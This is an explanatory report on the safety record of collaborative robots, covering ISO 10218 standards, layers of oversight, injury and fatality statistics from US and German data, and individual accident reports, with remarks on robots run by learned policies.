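# Workplace safety evidence from collaborative robots and what it shows about sharing space with AI-controlled robots

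## Collaborative robots and the kinds of oversight around them

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot arm that manufacturers sell to work near people without a fence between them. Cobots are usually lighter and slower than the arms that weld car bodies, and they can stop on contact. Workshops use them to load machines, pack boxes and drive screws. The first ones went into use around 2008, so cobots provide the longest record of people sharing space with machines that react to them.

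That record matters beyond cobots because companies have begun to test robots whose movements come from a trained neural network instead of a written program. How does oversight weaken when people work close to a machine that adapts to its surroundings, and how much of what researchers learned from cobots still holds for these newer robots? Answering these questions requires some background on the machines, the safety rules, and the people and devices meant to catch a dangerous movement before it hurts someone.

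### From fences to shared floors

Industrial robots are much older than cobots. The American engineer George Devol filed a patent for a programmable arm in 1954, and the resulting machine, the Unimate, was shown in Chicago in 1961, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article from the US standards institute ANSI. General Motors used it in a die-casting plant. It was designed to handle parts of up to 500 pounds at high speed, and an arm of that kind repeats its stored movements even if someone is standing in the way.

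On 25 January 1979 a robot killed a person for the first time on record. Robert Williams, aged 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where an automated system used one-ton wheeled vehicles with mechanical arms to fetch castings from tall racks. The system was giving wrong stock counts (or, by another account, working too slowly), so Williams climbed into the racks to fetch parts by hand, and one of the vehicles struck him. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, his family claimed in court that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was near. A jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay $10 million. Litton tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had not sent Williams for training and had let him enter the racks without shutting the machine down. The courts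 turned Litton down because it had already settled with the family, which left open how much of the blame belonged to Ford.

For most industrial robots, the solution to this kind of accident was to keep people out. *Robotics in the Workplace*, an overview by NIOSH, the US government's research institute for occupational safety, describes traditional robots as working in cells and cages away from workers. A fence with a gate that stops the robot when opened is crude, but it requires very little judgement from anyone. It also takes up floor space and prevents a person and a robot from doing a task together.

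The word "cobot" dates from 1996, when it referred to devices that steered a heavy load while the worker pushed it. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin, engineers at Northwestern University, built these devices, which were safe because they had no power of their own. Modern cobots move under their own power. According to Universal Robots' *UR Celebrates 10 year anniversary of selling the first cobot*, Linatex, a Danish supplier of plastics and rubber, bought a UR5 arm in December 2008 to load a computer-controlled cutting machine. Linatex installed the arm beside its employees with no cage, and staff with no programming experience programmed it themselves. The claim that this was the first cobot sold is Universal Robots' own, although the trade association's timeline, IFR's *robot history*, also dates the UR5 to 2008. A workshop that can set up a robot without outside specialists may also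 do without the people who would otherwise have checked the installation.

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for integrators, who build robots into working installations. The 2011 edition named four ways for people and robots to work together but gave almost no detail on how to do it safely. ISO (2016) provided that detail in a supplementary specification, ISO/TS 15066, more than seven years after Linatex took delivery of its robot.

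Most of the cobot evidence concerns two of those four methods. Under power and force limiting (PFL), the robot may touch a person, but the force and pressure of the contact must stay below set limits for each part of the body. The integrator keeps within them by limiting the arm's speed and force and by avoiding sharp or narrow surfaces. Under speed and separation monitoring (SSM), sensors track where people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can touch it. The gap it has to keep, the protective separation distance, depends on how fast the person and the robot are moving and how long the robot takes to stop. (The other two methods are a monitored stop while a person is in the shared space, and hand guiding, in which the worker leads the arm.)

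### What the 2025 revision changed

ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, according to the trade publication The Robot Report (*ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). The most detailed comparison of the old and new editions is *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), which goes through them chapter by chapter.

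The new text drops the term "collaborative robot" and defines a "collaborative application" instead, because the danger depends on the whole installation: the arm, the gripper, the part in the gripper, the program and the surroundings. An arm that moves foam blocks can be harmless, but the same arm can badly injure someone when it carries a blade. Choosing a particular robot therefore cannot guarantee safety. "Cobot" remains a trade name for the arm, and most research still uses it in that sense.

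Most of ISO/TS 15066 moved into Part 2. Integrators who rely on PFL must now measure the forces and pressures of contact, and the formula for the separation distance is in a binding annex. The table of force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body is still formally only informative, although the binding text refers to it. The older specification still exists, and Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, expects it to become a standard in its own right.

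The new edition divides robots into two classes. Class I covers arms with a mass of no more than 10 kilograms, a maximum force of 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag) and a top speed of 250 millimetres per second. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is Class II. The 2011 edition set one reliability requirement for the safety-related controls of all robots. The new edition keeps it for Class II but lowers it for Class I, which is one of the few places where the revision relaxes a rule. Hartmann and colleagues interpret this change as a way to make small, weak robots cheaper to build safely.

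Manufacturers must also provide many more safety functions, which are control functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Nelson Shea says Part 1 now requires more than 20, up from "just a few". She chaired the ISO working group and works for Universal Robots, so she knows the text well but has a commercial interest in its reputation. She thinks the revision mostly writes down what careful readers could already infer from the old edition. That may be fair for established manufacturers, but it is less clear for a small firm that never read the 2011 edition closely. The written list at least gives such a firm something to check against. Nelson Shea expected the old edition to remain valid until about spring 2027.

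The standard has limits that matter for newer machines. According to ISO (2025), Part 2 does not cover places open to the public, medical uses, household products, or the hazards of mobility when an arm rides on a moving platform. The standard therefore covers an arm on a cart while it handles parts, but does not cover the cart's driving.

### One cobot and one milling machine

An example helps explain the vocabulary of machine safety. In a small workshop, a cobot loads a milling machine. The arm lifts a metal blank from a tray, places it in the machine's vice, waits, and takes out the finished part. A worker refills the tray every half hour and measures a few parts by hand.

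Suppose the workshop caps the arm's speed at 250 millimetres per second whenever the worker is near. The cap is a safety function. The robot's main computer plans the movements, and a separate, simpler computer, the safety controller, checks the arm's actual speed and stops the robot if it exceeds the cap, whatever the main software has commanded. An engineer therefore has to show that the small, simple system is reliable, but doesn't have to show the same for the large, changeable one.

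Engineers grade that reliability in performance levels from a (lowest) to e. Class II robots need level d, or PL d, which allows between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours, according to *PL (Performance Level)*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer Keyence. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to do its job, so an injury also requires a person to be in the wrong place at that time. Newer editions of the underlying standard call the figure an average frequency instead of a probability, but DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance body, says the change has no technical effect.

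If the workshop runs its cobot 2,000 hours a year, a single PL d function would fail dangerously once in 500 to 5,000 years on average. Across 10,000 such robots, there would be 2 to 20 dangerous failures a year. At level b, which is enough for Class I, there would be 60 to 200.

PL d covers whether the cap works when the arm goes too fast, not whether 250 millimetres per second was the right cap. That decision is part of the risk assessment, a documented check of the hazards in one particular installation. The assessor has to ask where the arm could trap a hand (probably against the vice or the door frame), whether the blanks have sharp edges, whether the arm passes at the height of a seated worker's face, and who else comes near, such as a cleaner or a repair technician. The 2025 edition of Part 2 lists 22 kinds of task for the assessor to consider, up from 10, and they range from commissioning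 to disposal. The workshop should repeat the assessment when something changes, even if the change seems as minor as a new part.

### Four layers of oversight

Oversight here means everything that can detect and correct dangerous robot behaviour. A cobot has four layers of oversight, which work at very different speeds.

The safety functions act within a fraction of a second and work equally well at any hour, but they enforce only the limits someone has entered. If a workshop switches from smooth plastic blanks to sharp steel ones without changing the speed cap, the safety controller will keep enforcing the old cap with PL d reliability, even if that cap is now too high.

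The worker reacts more slowly but can notice things that no engineer thought of, such as a part slipping out of the gripper or a colleague leaning in from the wrong side. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, has a chapter on robots in its technical manual for inspectors. The chapter lists over-familiarity as the most common human error. People who know an installation well put themselves in a hazardous position while they program, troubleshoot or maintain it. The manual gives no figures for this, so the claim is best read as the regulator's experience. It also lists time pressure, which can come from the employer or from the workers themselves.

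The employer's risk assessment works on a scale of months and years. An outside integrator often carries it out, ideally with the employer and workers taking part, but the employer remains responsible for keeping the installation in order afterwards. OSHA describes regular tests to check how quickly the robot stops, whether the safety distances are still right and whether anyone has changed the safety settings. The employer can check the settings quickly by comparing the controller's checksum, a short code that changes if any setting changes, with the one from the last inspection. A match shows that the settings are the same as before, but they may no longer suit the work.

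This layer of oversight is probably weakest where cobots are most attractive. Nelson Shea points out that many companies buy the equipment and assemble it themselves, and may think Part 2 does not apply to them even though they have become the integrator. Linatex set up its UR5 in much this way.

The public authority is the overseer furthest from the robot. It makes rules, inspects some workplaces and investigates some accidents, often long after the robot went into use. In the United States, OSHA applies general rules to robots, such as cutting off power before maintenance, and refers to industry standards for most robot-specific matters. The standards it lists include the American version of ISO/TS 15066. An inspector will mostly see a working cobot and a file of documents, so the quality of the inspection depends a good deal on how good the file is.

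The four layers of oversight are not fully independent, because a mistake in the risk assessment can pass through all of them. The safety functions enforce limits that come from the assessment, the worker assumes that somebody chose those limits carefully, and the inspector reads the same assessment.

### Three grades of machine

An adaptive machine changes its motion in response to people or its surroundings, and how it does so greatly affects how well anyone can oversee it.

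The simplest robots run a fixed program and adapt only by stopping. OSHA describes their movements as predictable as long as the parts and surroundings stay the same, but even then people get surprised. A long program may include a movement that happens once a day, or call another program that runs at a different speed, so someone who has watched the arm for an hour may not have seen either.

Other robots react to sensors according to rules that an engineer has written. The milling-machine cobot would be one of these if a floor scanner slowed it whenever the worker came within two metres, or if it used a camera to detect how the blanks were lying in the tray. These robots' movements vary from one cycle to the next, but an engineer can still list the conditions that trigger each reaction and test them one at a time. The methods in ISO 10218 assume roughly this.

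A learned policy is a neural network, trained on data or in simulation, that turns sensor readings into robot motion. Nobody writes its rules, so developers have no list of conditions to check. They can test it in many situations but cannot tell in advance what it will do in a new one. One prominent type, the vision-language-action model, produces movements from camera images and a plain-language instruction. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes how such a model could send an arm into a worker's space by misreading the instruction, detecting an object that is not there, or planning an unexpected path. According to the survey, the key question in factories is whether safety-certified control layers can keep these decisions within bounds. Such layers would extend the arrangement in the workshop, where a safety controller caps the speed of a robot whose main software nobody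 fully trusts.

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of large trained models for industrial robots, reports that the literature consistently treats safety as the condition for using these models in shared workspaces, but that overly cautious stops reduce efficiency. A robot that stops too often gives its owner a reason to loosen its safety limits. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) finds no dedicated safety standard yet for robots that walk on two legs.

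Almost all the evidence on cobot safety comes from machines with fixed programs or programmed reactions. Learned policies are too new in workplaces to have much of a record. Some findings should still apply to them, because an arm of a given mass, shape and speed presses on a hand equally hard whatever software controls it. Workers' sense of where the arm will go next may not carry over, because they build it by watching the same cycle hundreds of times, and a robot running a learned policy may not repeat its movements.

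## Injury statistics from workplaces with robots

Public authorities learn how dangerous a kind of machine is largely by counting the people it injures. Robot injuries are hard to count because agencies designed their injury records for other purposes, such as paying medical bills, and for most of the period the national US coding system had no separate code for robots. Researchers therefore have to search short accident descriptions for words such as "robot" and read the matches.

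### Twenty years of claims in Ohio

The largest collection of robot injuries analysed so far comes from Ohio, a state with many car and plastics factories. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses claims from the state fund that insures about two thirds of Ohio's workers against workplace injuries. The fund pays for medical treatment and, after a longer absence, part of the lost wages. The researchers, most of them at NIOSH, had to identify robot injuries from the description of the incident in each claim, which is usually one to three sentences long.

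The researchers searched for more than 40 terms, including "cobot", "manipulator", "teach pendant" (the handheld controller for programming an arm) and a few misspellings of "robot", and found 2,399 claims. Three reviewers then read each description and rated how likely it was that a robot had played a part, which left 1,076 claims. This step was needed because keyword searches return many irrelevant cases. For example, a search for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* returns a death from natural causes.

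Most of the Ohio injuries were minor. In 917 of the claims (85%), the fund paid only for medical care and the worker missed a week at most. The other 159 claims accounted for 91% of the total cost of $8.3 million. Claims from six people who could never work again made up almost half of the total. One person died. Open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses. Three quarters of the claims came from manufacturing, and another 98 came from temporary workers placed by agencies in manufacturing jobs. OSHA's manual for inspectors attributes many robot accidents to over-familiarity, but temporary workers are often unfamiliar with both the workplace and the machine.

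Claims fell by 51% over the twenty years, and those with longer absences fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the safety standards published during the period may have contributed, but the study has no comparison group. Claims also fall when factories close, when firms leave the state fund to insure themselves, or when workers stop reporting injuries. The series also ends in 2020, when the pandemic shut many factories for weeks. Manufacturing claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020.

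### What "collaborative" meant to the coders

According to the study, 75.7% of the claims involved robotic arms "for collaborative applications". This category is much looser than "cobots", so the figure does not show that three quarters of the injuries involved cobots.

Two reviewers read each description again and recorded four features of the robot and its surroundings, and a third reviewer looked at the cases on which they disagreed. They often could not tell:

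| Feature | Most common finding | Other finding | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 937 fixed | 64 mobile | 75 |
| Collaboration | 815 "collaborative" | 34 autonomous or automatic | 227 |
| Cage | 336 uncaged | 150 caged | 590 |
| Power | 522 powered | 202 unpowered | 352 |

The reviewers counted a claim as collaborative if it involved an application such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection or welding. They took the definition from ISO 10218, which requires a person and a robot to share a workspace, but industrial robots behind fences also commonly do these jobs. A worker who loads parts for a large welding robot could therefore be counted. Welders and related trades had the most claims of any occupation, with 123.

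The dates also rule out a literal reading of the 815 collaborative claims. Linatex, one of the first buyers of a modern cobot, did not get its arm until December 2008. If claims declined steadily, about half of the 1,076 were from 2001 to 2008. Even if every later claim had been collaborative, some 260 of the 815 would have to come from before modern cobots were on sale.

The figures on cages support the same conclusion. Only 336 claims definitely involved an uncaged robot. Even if all of them were collaborative claims, the other 479 collaborative claims involved a caged robot or had descriptions too short to show whether the robot was caged.

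Suresh and colleagues do not mention this problem in their otherwise frank limitations section. They say the total is an undercount because the fund leaves out the self-employed, many contingent workers and most very large employers, the search may have missed some cases, and workers may not file claims if they fear retaliation or do not understand the system. They could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for all employers. They also warn that the results may not apply outside Ohio.

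The 815 claims still give a rough count of people hurt while working with some kind of robot. They suggest that people were working close to industrial robots long before manufacturers sold robots for that purpose. It is unknown how many of the robots were cobots.

### Severe injuries and deaths

OSHA also collects reports of severe injuries from employers. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, searched these reports for 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, which led to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which led to 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. The researchers recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot. They also ask for more structured and detailed reports, because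 the existing ones often omit information researchers need.

Seventy-seven accidents in eight years is a small number for a country the size of the United States, but the reports cover only some of the accidents that happen. Employers have to report an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. The reports come from only 32 of 54 states and territories, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, a study that uses the same database. The other 22 run their own safety programmes.

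The threshold matters especially for cobots because an arm with working force limits should leave a bruise at worst, and a bruise does not normally lead to one of these reports. A cobot could bump into people every day without appearing in the database. It would appear if it crushed a finger against a machine or cut someone with a sharp part, but the report might call it a robot arm without identifying it as a cobot.

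The death count is probably more complete, because it does not depend on a single report from the employer. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths involving robots in a national census of workplace deaths, which draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news reports and government files. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the deaths, and in 32 cases the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. Most of the cases appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. More than half of the people who died were near the robot because someone was maintaining it.

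Deaths stayed roughly level, with 19 in the first thirteen years and 22 in the last thirteen. Worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 a year over a similar period, so deaths per robot probably fell. However, worldwide sales are a poor measure of how many robots were running in American factories.

The quality of the records also changed. The share of descriptions that mentioned maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, and the share that named the type of robot rose from 53% to 91%. Layne points out that better records could explain both increases, so maintenance may not have become more dangerous.

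Counts of robot-related deaths depend on how researchers search and what they accept as a robot. NIOSH earlier counted 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, a figure that Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, a law firm's summary, still quotes. Layne's later count covers two more years but has 41 deaths. Layne explains that there is no unambiguous definition of a robot and that the later count includes only cases where the description confirmed that a robot was involved.

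Each of the three data sets misses cases. Layne counts six deaths in Ohio, while the Ohio claims contain one. The two periods overlap only partly, which may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that very large employers insure themselves, so their injuries don't appear in the claims. At least 29 of Layne's 41 deaths happened at employers with more than 100 people. Michigan also had six deaths, but it runs its own safety programme, so its injuries are missing from the reports that Sanders and colleagues searched.

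### The missing cobot count

None of these studies separates cobots from other robots, and no national authority appears to publish such a count. Germany is a good place to look for one because DGUV keeps detailed records and the country has many robots. Universal Robots' *Improvements in Robot Application Safety* includes some German figures that a retired DGUV expert gave to David Brandt, a technology officer at the company. In 2018, German workers had 35,732 accidents with stationary machinery that kept them off work for at least three days. Industrial robots were involved in 169 of them, less than half a percent. Those 169 accidents cover all types of industrial robots, and Brandt doesn't break them down further.

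According to INRS (2022), France's national research institute for occupational safety, companies choose cobots less for collaboration than because they are small, cheap and easy to program and do not need a cage. A briefing from the Austrian Parliament adds that most cobot applications are simple and many involve no interaction with a person. A count of cobot injuries would therefore mix arms that work next to someone all day with arms that nobody comes near for hours, and the number of cobots sold is a poor guide to how many people share a workspace with one.

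The count is missing partly because of how agencies code injuries. In 2019, NIOSH complained about the lack of standard codes for robot injuries, which "makes it hard to identify the frequency of incidents" (Claims Journal, 2019). At the time, for example, a death caused by a surgical robot had the same code as one caused by many other kinds of medical equipment.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has since revised its injury coding system. Starting with injuries from 2023, coders can record "autonomous or robotic system failure" as a contributing factor. This will help, but the code only covers failures, and a robot can hurt someone while doing exactly what its program tells it to do. The Bureau's summary of the changes does not mention cobots or any way to record whether a person and a robot were sharing a task. Suresh and colleagues suggest including the robot's model number in injury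 reports, which would at least let researchers look up what kind of machine it was.

Injuries involving robots that run learned policies will enter the same records. Even with the robot's model number, an investigator would need to know which version of the software was running, because the same arm can run a fixed program one month and a neural network the next, and an update can change how the network moves the arm.

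### Why the counts do not give a rate

Even a perfect count of cobot injuries would not tell anyone how dangerous cobots are, because that also depends on how much time people spend near them. The usual way to handle this is to divide injuries by hours of work. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, give the standard US formula:

injury rate = (number of injuries in a year ÷ total hours worked by all employees) × 200,000

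The injury rate per 100 full-time workers is the number of injuries multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the total hours worked. The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. A factory with 250 employees, 500,000 hours of work and 10 injuries has a rate of 4.

An injury rate for cobots would divide the number of injuries they cause by the hours people spend within reach of one. Employers record how long their staff work, but not normally how long someone stands next to a particular arm. Without these hours, even the direction of a trend is uncertain. Ohio's claims fell by 51%. If people there spent twice as many hours near robots in 2020 as in 2001, the injury rate per hour fell by about three quarters, but if they spent 60% fewer, it rose by more than a fifth.

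Brandt divides the German accidents by the number of robots instead. This gives 0.00043 accidents per robot in 2020, or about one for every 2,300 robots, with an average improvement of 6 to 7% a year since 2013. He compares this with a US estimate that 8% of forklifts are involved in an accident each year, which would make a forklift 186 times as risky. The comparison favors robots because a forklift usually has a driver whenever it moves, and often people walking around it, whereas a robot in a fenced cell may run for days with nobody near it.

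Accident rates per robot can mislead because they ignore how much time people spend near each machine. Suppose a technician spends 10 hours a year inside the fence of a welding robot, and a worker spends 1,000 hours a year beside a cobot. If each machine had 0.00043 accidents a year, the welding robot would have 43 accidents per million hours of human presence and the cobot 0.43. The two would have the same rate per robot, although the welding robot was a hundred times as dangerous per hour. Accidents per cobot can also fall without any cobot becoming safer, for example if a company buys a hundred cobots and puts them where nobody works.

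The missing hours also prevent anyone from checking the engineers' calculations against experience. If 10,000 robots each ran 2,000 hours a year, a single PL d safety function would fail dangerously 2 to 20 times a year across all of them. At the German rate, these robots would have about 4 accidents a year. The similarity is a coincidence, because many robot accidents occur without any failure of a safety function, and many failures occur when nobody is close enough to get hurt. Comparing the two would require knowing how often people were within reach and what went wrong in each accident.

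### Workplaces with and without robots

Another approach avoids part of this problem by comparing all injuries, whatever their cause, in workplaces with more and fewer robots. Injury rates can then be based on the total hours everyone works, which employers do record. However, the results don't show which injuries, if any, robots caused.

Gihleb and colleagues studied injuries in American workplaces between 2005 and 2011. They had OSHA injury rates for about 80,000 workplaces a year but no information on which of them had robots, so they estimated how exposed each local labour market was to robots. They took the number of robots per worker in each industry nationally and weighted it by how many people in the area had worked in that industry in 1990, so an area with many car factories got a high figure.

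Something else, such as a boom in one industry, could have affected both robot adoption and injuries in the US. To reduce this risk, the researchers used only the part of American robot adoption that they could predict from adoption in European countries.

"Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health" found that an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers a year, compared with an average of 7.1. The actual increase between 2005 and 2011 was only about 0.37 robots per 1,000 workers, which implies about 0.33 fewer injuries per 100 workers. The effect came almost entirely from manufacturing. The paper found no sign that injury rates were already falling between 1996 and 2001 in areas that later got more robots.

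The researchers found that people in areas more exposed to robots were less likely to work in the most physically demanding occupations, and they think robots took over heavy tasks. A study of Chinese cities by Luo and colleagues (2025), summarised by VoxDev, also links industrial robots to safer workplaces. These results are limited evidence about shared workspaces, since nearly all industrial robots in the American data would have been conventional arms. OSHA's sample was also skewed toward larger workplaces in hazardous industries. Exposure was measured across whole areas, so some of the workers in the data may never have seen a robot.

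*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023) compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its traditional ones, using data from more than 140 US sites between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Most of Amazon's robots in those years were low vehicles that carried shelves of goods to workers at fixed stations, usually across an area closed to people. The workers therefore depended on the robots all day but had little chance of colliding with one.

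Severe injuries were 40% lower at the robotic sites, but non-severe injuries were 77% higher. *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, from Greenwood's own university, George Mason, says severe injuries include broken bones, bad falls and others that keep people off work. Non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems that often lead to lighter duties but no absence. The increase in non-severe injuries was sharpest around the Prime Day sales and the winter holidays, when orders peak.

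Burtch and colleagues also read thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers to help explain the injury figures. People at robotic sites wrote that the job was less exhausting because they no longer had to walk long distances or lift as much. They also described more repetitive work and much higher targets, in some cases two to three times as many items picked per hour. Some burned out and others "zoned out". The researchers conclude that the faster pace explains at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries.

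Amazon said in a statement from its robotics business that its recordable and lost-time injury rates were both lower at robotic sites than at other sites in 2022, but it did not publish either rate. Recordable injuries include minor ones that need more than first aid, so the lower recordable rate seems at first to contradict the 77% increase.

The two findings could both be true. Suppose a traditional warehouse has 100 injuries a year, 70 of them severe. Applying the researchers' percentages gives 42 severe and 53 non-severe injuries, for a total of 95, slightly fewer than before. If only 50 of the 100 were severe, the total would rise to about 119. The total falls only if severe injuries make up more than about two thirds of the original injuries. Amazon's figures also cover a later year, and its robots and targets may have changed. Publishing the rates for each type of site would resolve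 most of the uncertainty.

The Amazon study also has weaknesses. Amazon decides which warehouses get robots, and those sites may differ in age, size or the goods they handle. Whether an injury counts as severe also depends partly on the employer. A sprained wrist counts as non-severe if the manager can find the worker light work, and as severe if the manager sends the worker home. If robotic sites have more light work to offer, some injuries there would be counted as non-severe instead of severe, even though the workers were hurt just as badly. This could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it, since the researchers also found the increase at busy times and workers' accounts fit a faster pace.

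Gihleb and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern. Robots reduced injuries that led to restricted duties or a transfer to another job, but had no significant effect on injuries that kept people off work. They note that other researchers doubt how well employers report days away, so the result for those injuries is less certain. The difference may also reflect the type of work, since welding and casting robots take over work that strains people's backs, while warehouse robots take over the walking and leave people to pick items faster than before. Whether robots make work safer therefore seems to depend on which tasks are left to people and how fast they have to do them.

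### Harm without a collision

Of the 1,076 Ohio claims, 623 involved contact with objects or equipment, and 453 (42%) had other causes. Overexertion accounted for 222, including back strain from lifting robot parts and muscle strain from repeatedly loading a robot. Falls, slips and trips accounted for 114, and exposure to harmful substances or environments for 93. In 202 claims, the robot had no power at the time.

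In 165 of the 623 contact injuries, the person struck an object or a piece of equipment rather than being hit by a moving arm, as someone might by standing up under a parked gripper.

These other injuries also made up a larger share of the cost than of the claims. Falls accounted for 11% of the claims and 30% of the cost, although a few very expensive cases can shift such shares a great deal. In construction, five falls accounted for nearly all of the $1.29 million cost of the sector's 15 claims.

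Force limits and separation monitoring would have prevented few of these injuries. A safety controller can check how fast the arm moves and how hard it presses, but it has no information about how many parts an hour the person beside it has to load. Whoever sets the production target decides that. The risk assessment may cover the target if the assessor asks about it, but raising the target a year later would not change the controller's settings or their checksum. A learned policy could add to the problem if further training makes the robot faster and managers expect the person to keep up.

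Gihleb and colleagues also found that deaths related to drugs and alcohol rose in American areas more exposed to robots, as did the number of days on which people reported poor mental health. The researchers suspect the cause was job loss and the fear of it. In Germany, where robots did not lead to the same job losses, they found no significant effect on mental health, while physically intense work and disability both fell slightly.

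## Accident reports and what the injured person was doing

Unlike injury counts, accident reports describe the minutes before an injury, usually in a few sentences but occasionally in several pages. They cover what the injured person was trying to do, which machines were running and what should have kept the person away from them.

### The third cycle

The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, contains OSHA's summary of an accident at an American workplace on 29 March 2018. A 63-year-old employee entered a robotic cell to troubleshoot and adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the three robots in order to watch them run and confirm that the problem was gone. The robots completed two cycles without trouble. During the third, the employee stepped into one robot's pod. The robot came down on the employee's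 head and pushed it onto a jig, a frame that holds parts in position. A probe on the jig pierced the skull, and the employee died.

Nothing in OSHA's summary suggests that the robot moved differently in the third cycle. The two uneventful cycles before it were good evidence that the sensor worked, but nobody had been standing in the pod during them, so they didn't show that it was safe to enter. The summary doesn't explain why the employee went in. They may have wanted a closer look or misjudged the timing.

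The usual protection for repair work is lockout, in which the worker cuts the power and puts a personal padlock on the switch so that nobody can restart the machine while someone is inside. Lockout protects a worker who is adjusting a sensor, but it cannot protect them while they check the adjustment, because the robots have to be running. Checking requires another safeguard, such as a closed gate or a device that stops the robots when someone enters. The summary mentions neither. Either the cell had no such device, the device failed to stop the robot, or the employee was already inside the cell when the robots restarted.

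Two cycles would show even less about a robot running a learned policy, which may not repeat its movements.

### Doors, beams and sensor fields

On 5 February 2019, a worker who was troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed its interlocked door. An interlock is a switch that stops a machine when the door opens and lets it run when the door shuts. The robotic arm struck the worker and ruptured their intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. OSHA's summary does not explain why the worker closed the door or what started the arm. But a door switch detects only whether the door is shut, so closing the door from the inside removed the switch's protection.

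The safety magazine ISHN describes a similar weakness. Following the employer's normal practice, a worker entered a robot's cage without locking out any equipment and tried to free a jammed arm. The worker tripped an electric eye, a sensor that reacts when something interrupts a beam of light, which started the arm's cycle. The robot arm struck the worker's arm and injected grease into it. The employer argued that lockout was unnecessary because the robot arm could not move once the gate was open and anyone inside would notice the gate closing.

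In a third accident, which involved no fence, a 45-year-old dock coordinator died on 9 December 2015 at a water bottling company in Washington State that used driverless forklifts. The fullest account is the Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), from a state team that investigates deaths at work. Each forklift had sensors that stopped it and sounded an alarm when something was in its path. The manufacturer's manual instructed workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, after which someone would have to reset the vehicle by hand. If nobody pressed the stop, the forklift resumed work as soon as the obstacle was gone.

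Strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks, and other employees said these strips frequently set off the alarm. Investigators believe the man bent or knelt under the raised forks, where the sensors did not reach, to pull out a strip. Once the strip was gone, the system reset and the forks came down on him. A colleague who heard noises over the radio found him slumped over the vehicle, which then began to move again until the colleague pressed the emergency stop. This account is based on preliminary data, and nobody saw the forks fall.

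In all three accidents, the control system relied on a signal that was a poor indicator of whether a person was there. A PL d rating would not have solved this, because it limits how often a safety function fails, and the forklift's sensors appear to have worked as designed. The mistake was to treat a clear sensor field as permission to move.

The Washington investigators recommended training on the hazards of automated vehicles, with refresher courses and spot checks. In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues add that employers should write the manufacturer's safety requirements into their own procedures. Both measures would help, but they depend on every worker pressing the button every time a scrap of plastic sets off an alarm. Requiring a manual reset after every stop would protect people who forget to press it.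 It would also delay work at each alarm, and the alarms were frequent.

A death in 1984 gives a reason to doubt that training is enough on its own. According to CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, a robot pinned a die-cast operator who had finished the manufacturer's course on 1 July of that year. The course had taught him not to enter the robot's range while it was running, but co-workers had seen him do so before. The air hose for cleaning could reach the floor anywhere inside that range, so the quickest way to clean was dangerous. A worker at the next station heard the hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look, because the spot was not visible from there. Layne reports a similar delay in the 1979 death of Robert Williams at Ford, where the robot kept working and nobody found him for 30 minutes.

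### One machine off, another running

A person working on one robot can be injured by another that is still running. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*, which repeats OSHA's summary, a man was working on one automated guided vehicle on 12 June 2021 when a second one approached and broke his leg with its forks. In the same year, an engineer at Tesla's Texas factory began work on three robots without realising that only two of them were off. The third pinned him against a surface, drawing blood from his back and arm, until another worker pressed an emergency stop. Fortune (2023) relayed this account from a report by The Information based on two unnamed witnesses. Tesla did not respond to Fortune's questions.

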